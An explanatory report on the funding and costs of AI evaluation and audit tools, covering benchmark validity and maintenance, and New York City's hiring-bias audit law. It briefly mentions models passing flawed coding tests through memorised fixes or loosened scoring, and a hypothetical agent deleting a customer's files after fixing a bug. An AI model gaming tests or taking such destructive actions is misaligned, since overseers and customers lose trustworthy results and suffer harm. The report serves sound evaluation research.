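# Commercial adoption of AI evaluation and audit tools, and who pays before they are in routine use

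## How an evaluation tool gets from research to routine use

AI evaluation and audit tools are methods, datasets and software for finding out what an AI system can do, how it behaves, and whether its maker's claims about it are true. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found 445 articles presenting new tests for large language models, the technology behind chatbots, at six leading conferences up to 2024. Far fewer tests become ones that an AI company, a hospital or a regulator runs every time a new system arrives. Money explains a good part of the difference. Research budgets pay for inventing a test and customers pay for one that already works, but it is not obvious who pays for the checking, packaging and repair in between.

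### Evaluation, benchmark, audit and assurance

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do, or how it behaves. For example, a bank might put 300 typical customer questions to its new chatbot and count the wrong answers about overdraft fees. In one form of evaluation, red teaming, testers try to make the system fail or misbehave. The bank's staff might try to get the chatbot to reveal another customer's balance.

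A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems on which a model scores when its answer exactly matches the stored one.

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system or its developer against stated claims, rules or standards, and it ends in a reported finding. For example, if an employer uses software to rank job applicants, an auditor might compare how often it puts men and women through to interview, then report whether the gap exceeds the limit in the employer's own policy. An audit may include several evaluations, and it adds a standard for judging the results and an examiner who is accountable for the conclusion.

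AI assurance means measuring, checking and communicating whether an AI system can be trusted, and it includes evaluations, audits and certification. The term comes from accountancy, according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024). Without a standard, according to the same guide, "we have advice, not assurance". A boiler's safety certificate, for example, relies on a test, a published standard and a qualified inspector.

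A developer builds an AI model, and a deployer uses the model in its own product or operations. A third-party evaluator tests or audits systems that it neither built nor sells.

### Four stages

A tool starts as a prototype, which is a paper and the code behind it. The researchers have run the test on some models, on their own machines, and the results support the paper's argument. Research grants, university salaries and AI companies' research budgets pay for this work. Grants tend to end at publication, and the doctoral student who wrote the code moves on to the next paper.

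The prototype becomes a validated method when other people can repeat the test and get the same answer, and when there is evidence that it measures what it is meant to measure. Researchers call the second property construct validity. Publication does not guarantee either. Of the 445 articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes articles whose authors only suggested that their design better captured what users want.

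Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that few benchmarks, if any, have been properly validated in this way. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks on the same subject ranked the models alike. Agreement was often weak on safety subjects. Rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a test of social bias, were closer to those on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. A good BBQ score may therefore mainly show that a company's model reasons well, yet BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias benchmark that developers report with a commercial release. Somebody has to do further work before a buyer can rely on the score, although weak agreement doesn't prove that a test is bad, because two benchmarks can define bias differently and both be sensible.

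Establishing that an evaluation method is valid differs from checking that the tester is competent. A nurse can read a thermometer correctly even when the thermometer is two degrees out. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. They compare AI with medicines, where guidance from the US drug regulator calls for data showing that analytical procedures suit their purpose. A drug company that wants approval has a reason to pay for such data. For AI evaluation, they write, neither the standards nor the institutions for establishing a method's validity exist yet, so there is no obvious payer.

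A validated evaluation method becomes a usable product when strangers can run it, with documentation, support and enough security for customers' confidential data. It also needs constant repair. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computer tasks for AI agents, which are models that can use tools. Before release, people and language models had reviewed the tasks, and testers had tried to cheat them. Within months, the public issue trackers held over 50 open reports of defects, and the researchers' audit found faults in 28 tasks. In 43% of the faulty tasks, the cause was drift, meaning that a change to an outside software package, website or online service had broken the task.

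The repairs raised accuracy by over 10 percentage points in places and moved agents by up to three positions on the leaderboard, but the overall order hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means identical order). Most of the defects therefore matter less to a researcher who only wants to know which agent is better than to a company that needs to know whether an agent meets a fixed threshold. The people who most need the test to be maintained are customers far removed from its development, who may never have met its authors.

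Some of the obstacles are outside the toolmaker's control. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), evaluators who test a model through its developer's online interface face settings that change without warning, updates in the middle of a test, and tight limits on the number of queries. For this reason, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation infrastructure to include computers, datasets, and the funding and agreements that keep a test's resources available over time. In its study of twelve African evaluation projects, teams that designed a test without controlling those resources never reached more than partial independence.

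In the last stage, routine use, the test is run on every relevant release or purchase because a workflow, contract or rule requires it. A software team might set its release system to block any chatbot update that fails a privacy test. Downloads and citations are poor evidence of routine use, since a company can try a tool once and never use it again. Routine use brings the toolmaker its first dependable income, because AI systems keep changing and results for one version do not apply to the next.

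### The valley of death

The financing gap runs from the end of research funding to that first dependable income, and it covers validation, packaging and early upkeep. Science policy has an older name for it, the "valley of death", which the Phoenix Center, a US policy institute, credits to *Unlocking Our Future*, a 1998 report by the science committee of the US House of Representatives. World IP Review's *Tech transfer* (2015) describes an inventor in the valley as someone whose government grant has run out and who does not yet have outside investors. *RAIL* (2026), a paper on a nine-level scale for the readiness of AI technology, links the phrase to the handoff from research to product.

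Some researchers don't see the valley of death as a fault. Auerswald and Branscomb (2003), in *Valleys of Death and Darwinian Seas*, instead described a sea in which the economically fittest technologies survive. Ferguson (2014) took a similar view in *A Policy Framed Analysis of the Valley of Death*, a dissertation on inventions at US universities, concluding that many inventions fail from natural market causes rather than a funding shortfall as such. Some AI tests surely should be abandoned too, such as a benchmark for a weakness that models no longer have. But this argument holds only if the price buyers will pay roughly matches a tool's value. There are three reasons to expect a mismatch for evaluation tools.

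### Why a useful test can fail to earn its keep

People can use a published test without having helped pay for it. If a university group spends a year building a benchmark for legal advice and posts it online, every law firm and AI company can run it the next day for free. Economists call this a public good, because one person's use does not leave less for others and the maker cannot keep anyone from using it.

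Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put the consequence into a small model. Let $I$ be the investment in a benchmark's validity, $B$ the validity that results, $V(B)$ its value to society and $C(I)$ the cost. Society does best by investing up to the point where

$$V'(B)\,\frac{\partial B}{\partial I} = C'(I),$$

that is, until the last bit of investment brings in exactly what it costs. A private producer captures only a fraction $\alpha$ of the value, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and so stops where $\alpha V'(B)\,\partial B/\partial I = C'(I)$, which comes sooner.

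In a hypothetical case, each month of validation costs $20,000, and successive months are worth $200,000, $120,000, $60,000 and $15,000 to all users together. The first three months are worth more than they cost. But a producer who captures an eighth of the value would receive only $25,000, $15,000 and $7,500 from those months, and so would stop after the first.

The size of the shortfall depends on $\alpha$, which a producer can raise by keeping the questions secret and charging for each run. Secrecy also helps because published questions leak into developers' training data, and scores then reflect memory. But secrecy prevents outsiders from inspecting the questions. Esposito and Zhang propose protecting questions still in use, publishing the procedures, and relying on sustained public or quasi-public funding. The funding has to be sustained because benchmarks become less useful as models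 improve. Systems passed the human level on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, within eighteen months of its introduction.

The second mismatch is that the tester or developer bears the cost, while much of the gain goes to users and the public. This would remain true even if nobody could copy a test. When a company spends months testing its symptom-checking app for dangerous advice, the patients who benefit are those who would otherwise have received that advice. They will never know they benefited, so they won't pay for the testing. A rival that skips the tests can make similar claims at lower cost. Brundage and colleagues warn of this problem in the market for the most capable models, where responsible developers have higher safety costs than less cautious competitors.

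They also argue that outside audits have benefits for developers, including earlier discovery of faults, an advantage with large customers and evidence to show in court. The claim is plausible, but many of the paper's authors have an interest in it because they work for organizations that evaluate or audit AI. These private benefits shrink the gap, but developers have reason to pay only for as much testing as suits them, which may be much less than would suit the patients.

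The third problem is that buyers cannot easily tell a good test from a bad one. Two firms might each sell a check for invented facts in chatbot answers, but one has spent a year validating its method and charges five times as much. Both deliver a tidy report, and the buyer cannot learn which report was right unless the chatbot later causes a scandal. The cheaper firm wins the contract, and the careful one has less reason to be careful next time. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad used car.

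AI systems themselves can sell to users who cannot be sure of their quality before committing to them. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) simulates such a market and argues that even a simple badge can reduce harmful adoption if it reliably flags bad systems. Benchmark scores are supposed to provide this kind of signal. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) describe them as proxies for capabilities that consumers cannot assess directly. But buyers then face the same difficulty in judging the scores.

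Official accounts suggest that buyers get little help judging the quality of AI assurance. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) said the quality of assurance goods and services in the UK was unclear. Certificates of competence existed, but their worth was hard to judge, and no nationally accredited body issued them. A year later, Kalkar and colleagues still found no criteria or institutions for accrediting or certifying AI evaluators.

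### Who could pay

Seven kinds of payer recur in discussions of AI testing. They come in at different points and want different things.

| Payer | Where the money usually enters | What the payer wants |
|---|---|---|
| Research funders | Prototype | New findings and publications |
| Donors, such as foundations | Prototype and validation | A public benefit, such as lower risk |
| Investors | Product | A company that grows or finds a buyer |
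| Developers | Any stage, mostly for tests of their own models | Early warning of faults; results to show customers |
| Deployers | Product and routine use | Evidence about a system they plan to buy or already run |
| Insurers | Routine use | Facts on which to price a policy |
| Governments | Any stage, as funder, customer or rule-maker | Public safety, a working market, testing skills of their own |

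Governments can support evaluation tools in ways other than grants. In *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024), the US agency NTIA favored more federal help for independent auditing and red teaming, including prizes, datasets, computing power, assistance with access to systems, and hiring. Developers can also contribute by offering free use of their models. Adan and colleagues consider such credits less secure than a donor's grant because the provider can withdraw them at its discretion.

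Few funders have paid for tests of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. At the start of 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, the organizations that assess these developers relied mostly on philanthropy and payments from the developers themselves.

When a developer pays for an evaluation, it often also chooses the examiner, an arrangement called auditee-pays. The choice of examiner matters as much as the source of the fee. Britain's financial regulator can order a review of a bank, appoint the reviewer itself and make the bank pay, so the bank cannot shop around. When a company can shop around, lenient examiners win repeat business. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that failed to get the top grade from one agency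 could go to another that would give it. Investors relied on the grades, which did not reflect the real risk.

An evaluator funded by a donor's grant rather than a developer's fee still needs the developer's permission to examine the next model, and Brundage and colleagues note that this alone may discourage unwelcome findings. They suggest payment by insurers, by regulators or from an industry-wide levy as alternatives, but they do not recommend any of them yet because evidence on how well such arrangements work is limited.

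## What it costs to build, run and maintain an evaluation

It costs money to write an evaluation's tasks and scoring rules, check that they work, run them on each new model, and keep them current. The last two costs continue for as long as anyone uses the evaluation.

### Building the tasks

In April 2026, Innovate UK, the British government's innovation agency, opened a grant competition called *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets*. It offered at least £4.5 million for benchmarks and datasets in health and life sciences or advanced materials. Each project had to cost between £500,000 and £750,000, last 6 to 12 months and end by 31 August 2027. Applicants had to form a consortium, and a university could not lead it.

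The grant pays up to 70% of a small firm's costs, 60% of a medium-sized firm's and 50% of a large firm's. Universities and charities doing non-commercial work can recover 80% to 100% of theirs, but together they may account for only a fifth of the project. No single partner may account for more than 70%. If a small firm takes on that maximum share of a £600,000 project, its costs are £420,000, of which the grant covers up to £294,000 and the firm must find at least £126,000. The firm's contribution would be at least £105,000 for the smallest project allowed and £157,500 for the largest.

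Applying for a grant also costs money. Innovate UK told applicants they might have a 10% chance of success, based on similar competitions. At that rate, if each application takes £8,000 of staff time, applicants spend a total of £80,000 for each grant awarded.

Funding ends with the project. By then the winners must have openly released the benchmark, its data and working software to run it. They must also produce a larger dataset, which they may license and which is more likely to earn income than the open release. The application form mentions a later "Phase 3 scale-up", but the rules commit no money to it. The rules also exclude routine packaging of existing AI tools without new AI development, so a team that already had a good test and only needed to document and support it for customers would probably not have qualified. The British government's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund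 is separate from this competition.

Labor accounts for much of the cost when people write the tasks. *AgentSynth* (2025) reports that TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work, took 3,000 hours for 175 tasks, or about 17 hours each. OSWorld, a test of computer use, took about 4.4 hours per task. At $25 an hour, a rough rate for graduate students, a task in TheAgentCompany would cost about $425. A lawyer or a biologist would charge several times as much.

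AI models can now do much of the work of building an evaluation. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, one model wrote the tasks, an automated checker sent them back for repair two or three times on average, and people audited the tasks that passed. Each accepted task cost about $35 to $40. The team still stopped at 40 tasks, citing the time and expense of building them and running models on them.

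Automation shifts some of the cost of building an evaluation from writing tests to checking them. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) turned recordings of programmers working with AI assistants into 242 coding tasks. A model wrote new tests for every task, including the 57.9% in which the programmers had left the project's test files unchanged. Such tests can reject a correct answer or accept an incomplete one. An extra round of checking, which included running the tests on deliberately broken solutions, raised their accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points.

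### Checking that the test works

The most direct way to check a task is to pay an expert who did not write it to complete it. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of work in consulting, banking and law, did this for 96 tasks, a fifth of its total. The experts averaged 1.37 hours per task, about 130 hours in all, and found minor problems in 10% of the tasks. At that rate, checking every task would have taken about 660 hours.

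Experts also supply a human baseline, which is the score a competent person gets. Without one, a 40% score could mean that the agent is weak or that the remaining tasks are impossible. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, paid biologists $200 for each finished task, with a five-hour limit. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgment in AI research, needed experts who are harder to find. It recruited 24 researchers with experience at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and paid each of them for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before the tasks began, or 96 to 384 hours in total.

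Some teams leave out the human baseline. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which tests agents that gather and organize information from the web, reports no controlled baseline but estimates that one would take three hours per task. With one person on each of the 110 tasks, that would cost $4,950 at $15 an hour, before platform fees, or $33,000 at $100 an hour.

Automatic scoring also needs checking. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR studied SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software. METR paid four maintainers of that software to review fixes that the automatic grader had passed, and they would have rejected many of them. The reviewers, whom METR recruited by cold email, covered only 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

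Repeat runs are the last part of validation, because an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a customer-service benchmark on which performance fell from 60% in a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in agents that handle phone calls. For the median system, the share of scenarios it passed at least once was 44 percentage points higher than the share it passed every time. An airline that wants to let an agent rebook flights needs to know the share it passes every time, which takes several runs to measure. Some calls also have to be rerun because the test itself goes wrong. In one check, the simulated customer made an error in 12% of calls, usually by straying from its instructions, and the software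 had to generate those calls again.

### Running it on each new model

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimated that the price of a given level of AI performance fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose, because newer models are larger and generate far more text while reasoning. In their example, if computing becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, the bill for the best model grows tenfold.

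This affects a tester more than an ordinary user. A shop whose chatbot already works well can pay less each year for the same quality, but a tester has to examine the newest models at whatever they cost. The finding is less certain for SWE-bench Verified, for which Gundlach and colleagues had only 21 price points. The benchmark's average costs were roughly flat, though a run cost thousands of dollars on some models.

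*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of one pass through each of five software benchmarks, using figures collected in June 2026. Running the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified cost $715 with Claude 5, $760 with GPT-5.5 and $935 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A version that includes images cost between $641 and $2,270. A team improving an agent may run a benchmark dozens of times in one development cycle, and 24 passes at $760 each would cost $18,240.

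Agent tests cost more than question-and-answer tests because an agent works in steps, and the model processes the whole history so far at each one. An agent fixing a bug, for example, opens a file, runs a command, reads the error message and tries again. Providers charge by the token, a short chunk of text. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history. Over 40 steps, the model processes 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 80,000 tokens, or 1.64 million. At $2 per million tokens, that costs $3.28, compared with less than half a cent for a single 2,000-token question answered in one step. Discounts for text that the provider has recently processed narrow the gap.

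The cost of running an evaluation depends on the agent's software as well as the model. Hugging Face reports that on one web-browsing benchmark, one agent cost $1,577 to run and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%.

Question sets are easy to shrink. Researchers cut MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. For agent tests, the best method Hugging Face describes keeps only tasks of middling difficulty, which cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Repeating each task soon cancels that saving. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that Terminal-Bench, for example, requires five attempts at each of its 89 tasks, or 445 attempts per agent.

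Stopping an agent early saves money within a task. Shi and colleagues describe an agent that made the correct one-line fix at step 23 and then kept testing until step 45. They trained a small prediction program on records of earlier agents to end a run once its confidence in the result is high enough. On SWE-bench Verified, it removed 26% of the steps and about 30% of the tokens, and agents' scores changed by 1.1 percentage points on average. A $760 pass might therefore cost around $530. A less cautious setting removed 63% of the steps but changed scores by 4.1 points.

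This trade-off works well for a developer comparing two drafts of an agent, but less well for a formal audit, where a one-point error could decide whether a system meets a fixed threshold. Stopping early could also miss bad behavior that comes later, such as an agent fixing the bug and then deleting a customer's files. And the prediction program needs past runs to learn from (7,805 for SWE-bench Verified), which a new benchmark doesn't have.

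The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks once each. Hugging Face estimates that eight runs of each would cost about $320,000. Some evaluation spending is duplicated, because developers, academics and auditors often run the same models on the same tests and publish only a final score. Sharing the full records would let several of them use the same run, but somebody would have to store and document the records.

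### Keeping it current

SWE-bench Verified shows how a carefully checked test can lose its value. Each problem is a bug report from one of 12 open-source projects, and the agent's fix must pass hidden tests. For the 2024 version, three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500. The score became standard in announcements of new models.

OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified, stopped using it in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to tests that reject correct answers and to leaked problems.

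At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4%. In one problem, the hidden tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so an agent that fixed the bug but chose another name could fail. The reviewed problems were ones that models found hard, so 59.4% overstates the rate for the whole benchmark. Even if every other problem was sound, about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were defective.

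The leak happened because the bug reports and their fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of some problems. The two faults make each other worse, because a model that has memorized the fix can also reproduce the function name the tests require, and so pass a problem that a better programmer would fail.

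OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* puts the share of broken tasks at about 30%. Automated screening flagged 286 suspect tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one, for a total of 1,430 reviews. If each review took an hour at $100, the reviews would have cost $143,000.

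OpenAI had its own reason to pay, because it uses such scores in decisions about releasing models. Others have less influence over a test's upkeep. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes an outsider's audit of the whole set, which judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The outsider reported the problem to the project and got no reply.

Users of a benchmark also bear some of the maintenance cost. The research group Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on the page where it publishes its own results for the test. It leaves out 16 problems that do not run reliably on its computers. When it upgraded the software around the test in February 2026, scores rose significantly, and it had to rerun key models to keep the comparison fair.

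AI can reduce this work but cannot yet take it over. Buchanan and colleagues used agents to look for defects in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The maintainers repaired 57% of the tasks the agents flagged, and the agents missed 29% of the repaired tasks. These figures may overstate the agents' accuracy, because their reports influenced which tasks were repaired. People still had to review every proposed fix, since some only hid the symptom, for example by loosening the scoring.

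### A worked three-year budget

The budget below is for an invented benchmark of 100 tasks in which an agent processes insurance claims. It assumes that skilled work costs $100 an hour including overheads, that a full-time engineer costs $200,000 a year, and that one attempt at one task costs $2, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified. Writing each task takes 17 hours, as it did for TheAgentCompany. The rate of 30 repairs a year for 100 tasks is close to the proportion of Terminal-Bench tasks that needed repair within months. The other quantities are guesses. The benchmark is released at the end of the first year.

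| Item | Working | Cost | Would a research grant cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Year 1** | | | |
| Writing tasks | 100 tasks × 17 hours × $100 | $170,000 | Yes |
| Software for running and scoring | Half a year of an engineer | $100,000 | Yes |
| Expert answers and human baseline | 100 tasks × 2 experts × 3 hours × $100 | $60,000 | Yes, if the applicants budget for it |
| Independent review | 100 tasks × 3 reviewers × 1 hour × $100 | $30,000 | Yes, if the applicants budget for it |
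| Repeat runs | 5 models × 8 attempts × 100 tasks × $2 | $8,000 | Yes |
| **Each of years 2 and 3** | | | |
| Testing new models | 20 models × ($1,000 for 5 attempts at each task + 8 hours × $100) | $36,000 | No |
| Repairing tasks | 30 tasks × 11 hours, including checks, × $100 | $33,000 | No |
| Replacing leaked or outdated tasks | 20 tasks × 26 hours, including validation, × $100 | $52,000 | No |
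| Running older models on the new version | 10 models × $1,000 | $10,000 | No |
| Support, security and documentation | Half an engineer's time | $100,000 | No |

The first year costs $368,000 and each later year $231,000, so three years cost $830,000. A grant that paid for the whole first year would cover 44% of that total. At the 70% rate that Innovate UK offers small firms, the grant would be $257,600, and the firm would have to pay the remaining $572,400.

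Cheaper task-writing lowers the total cost but raises the unfunded share, because the grant has less to pay for. If AI wrote the tasks for $40 each and validation costs stayed the same, the total would fall to about $598,000 and the unfunded share would rise from 56% to 66%. Longer tasks also raise the unfunded share, because each attempt costs more. At $12 an attempt, roughly what Claude 5 cost on the benchmark with the highest cost per task in Shi and colleagues' list, the total would be $1.17 million, with 65% of it unfunded.

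The assumption about support matters most. Without the half-time engineer, the team would save $200,000 over two years, but an insurer whose installation broke would have nobody to call. With the engineer, 23 customers paying $10,000 a year would almost cover the later costs. It would be easier to charge them for a private test set, such as those of Vals AI, which sells AI testing.

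## Bias-audit tools and New York City's hiring law

Testing hiring software for bias avoids most of the costs in that budget, because the main calculation is a division that free software can do. Since July 2023, New York City has also required employers that use certain hiring tools to get a new audit every year. If a legal requirement were enough to make a test routine, bias testing should be routine by now.

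### Free toolkits

Three free toolkits made bias tests widely available. Researchers at the University of Chicago released Aequitas in 2018, IBM released AI Fairness 360 the same year, and Microsoft started Fairlearn. Each toolkit takes a list of a system's decisions, with the sex, race or other group of each person, and calculates how the groups fared. One measure is the selection rate, the share of a group that the system picks. Others compare mistakes, such as how often the system turns down qualified women and qualified men. AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn also include methods for adjusting a model to narrow a gap.

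A university research center and two corporate research budgets funded the first versions of the toolkits. The toolkits bring in no license fees, so repairs depend on volunteers and any staff time sponsors give. A company that gives a toolkit away loses no customers if it stops maintaining it.

In an earlier survey of 152 audit practitioners, 62% used existing tools such as AI Fairness 360, but only 7% followed a standard framework for the whole audit. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) studied gaps in the available tools. They collected 390 audit tools between August 2022 and September 2023, and held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners from technology companies, startups, government agencies, universities and nonprofits.

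Nearly half of the tools helped people set standards, mostly through checklists and statements of principle, and few of those came with code or data. Another 116 measured how a system performs, including 27 that measured fairness. Only two helped auditors present their results to the public, and none helped them clean or organize data. Yet one government auditor estimated that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns meant and which ones made sense to combine.

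Many practitioners therefore adapted tools or wrote their own to get through the tedious parts of an audit. A journalist described building programs to copy data from websites, then fixing them repeatedly as they broke. A government auditor had to find and combine open-source components, which takes expertise that a small agency may not have. Others doubted that the popular methods were valid, or complained that nobody maintained the tools.

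More than three quarters of the 390 tools were free and open source, so the price of software can't have been the main obstacle. That share is probably too high for the whole market, because the search covered only publicly listed tools, mostly in English. The interviews began with the researchers' own professional contacts. Even so, the complaints match the financing gap described earlier. Funders had paid for the formulas, but auditors had to supply the labor needed to turn a formula into a finished audit.

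### What the law requires

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, and enforcement began on July 5, 2023, after two delays. The law covers automated employment decision tools, which score, rank or classify candidates for a job or promotion and "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of this kind of commercial software.

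An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The employer therefore pays for its own audit, although the auditor is not allowed to have a financial stake in the company. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

Most employers lease their hiring software, and the vendor holds the model and its training data. The city has authority over local employers but not over a vendor based elsewhere. An employer therefore has to pay for an audit of a product that neither it nor its auditor can fully inspect. Some vendors commission audits themselves and post them for customers to use. The rules also let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same product, which can spread the cost.

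The audit has to report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group:

$$\text{impact ratio of group } g = \frac{\text{selection rate of } g}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}$$

Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 120 of 300 women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.40, so the impact ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from federal discrimination enforcement, a ratio below 0.80 suggests that a practice may be discriminatory and deserves a closer look. The women's ratio is exactly at that threshold, and selecting one woman fewer would have lowered it to 0.79.

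Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.30 complies by publishing it, and the city's guidance does not require the employer to act on the result, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. Other discrimination laws still apply, so the published number could become evidence in a lawsuit.

The calculation is harder to interpret for tools that give each candidate a score. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this can hide bias. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if men hold all of the top 20 scores, an employer that interviews only those 20 candidates will meet no women.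 The researchers worked for Holistic AI, a company that sells these audits and had to use the measure they criticized.

The rules leave much of the audit up to the auditor. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect, how to interpret it, or whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring decision.

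*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by a group that carries out these audits, adds to the required calculations checks on how a company governs the tool and assesses its risks. The firm Eticas instead tried to make audits cheaper by building software, ITACA_144, to automate the required tests. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino describe the problems they met at the firm, including unreliable data and the law's narrow list of groups. An employer that only wants to comply has little reason to pay for the broader audit when it can buy the automated one.

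### What employers published

Early searches turned up few published audits, which were evidently hard to find even for people who knew what to look for. In September 2023, about ten weeks after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported public results from five companies, found with the help of tips from lawyers and auditors. An academic team had already found reports from 14 employers and five vendors within a month of the start date.

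That academic team then ran a larger search, reported in *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). The team gave 155 Cornell University students extra course credit to look for audits as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The search yielded audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and candidate notices from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, 14 had posted audits.

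These figures do not measure what share of employers broke the law, because an employer without an audit might not use a covered tool, and outsiders cannot check. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Their sample also came from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. Chains that hire thousands of shop or warehouse workers may behave differently.

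In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tried to find every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports, containing 116 audits, from 31 organizations. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had a published audit. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, though much of that software only stores and sorts applications and may fall outside the law.

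Many of the reports contained little information about the tool in actual use. Auditors may use invented test data when too little real data exists, and 16% of the reports relied on it. One auditor generated fake applicants' scores with a random-number function, which can't show how the real tool treats people. The law requires employers to disclose when they first used the tool, but the researchers could not find that date in 86% of the audits.

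Missing information about applicants was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the tool had evaluated some people whose sex or race the auditor did not know, and the calculation leaves those people out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could move the results. If a group has $a$ known applicants, of whom the tool selected $s$, and $x$ applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

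$$\frac{s}{a+x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s+x}{a+x}.$$

The lower limit applies if all the unknown applicants belong to this group and the tool rejected them all. The upper limit applies if they all belong to it and the tool selected them all. Suppose the tool in the earlier example had also evaluated 100 people of unknown sex. The women's selection rate could be anywhere from 120/400 = 0.30 to 220/400 = 0.55. If the men's rate stays at 0.50, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.60 or as high as 1.10, so the published 0.80 doesn't show whether the tool selected women at a lower rate than men.

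Under these extreme assumptions, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to a single group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. That still leaves many results that a reader could not rely on. One auditor had marked tools as having "passed" when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants.

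### How the city enforced it

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the law's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 information line about hiring tools. Three quarters of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One operator told a caller to complain to the employer.

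The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and how the company had posted its results. Department staff had not used their own workbook for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

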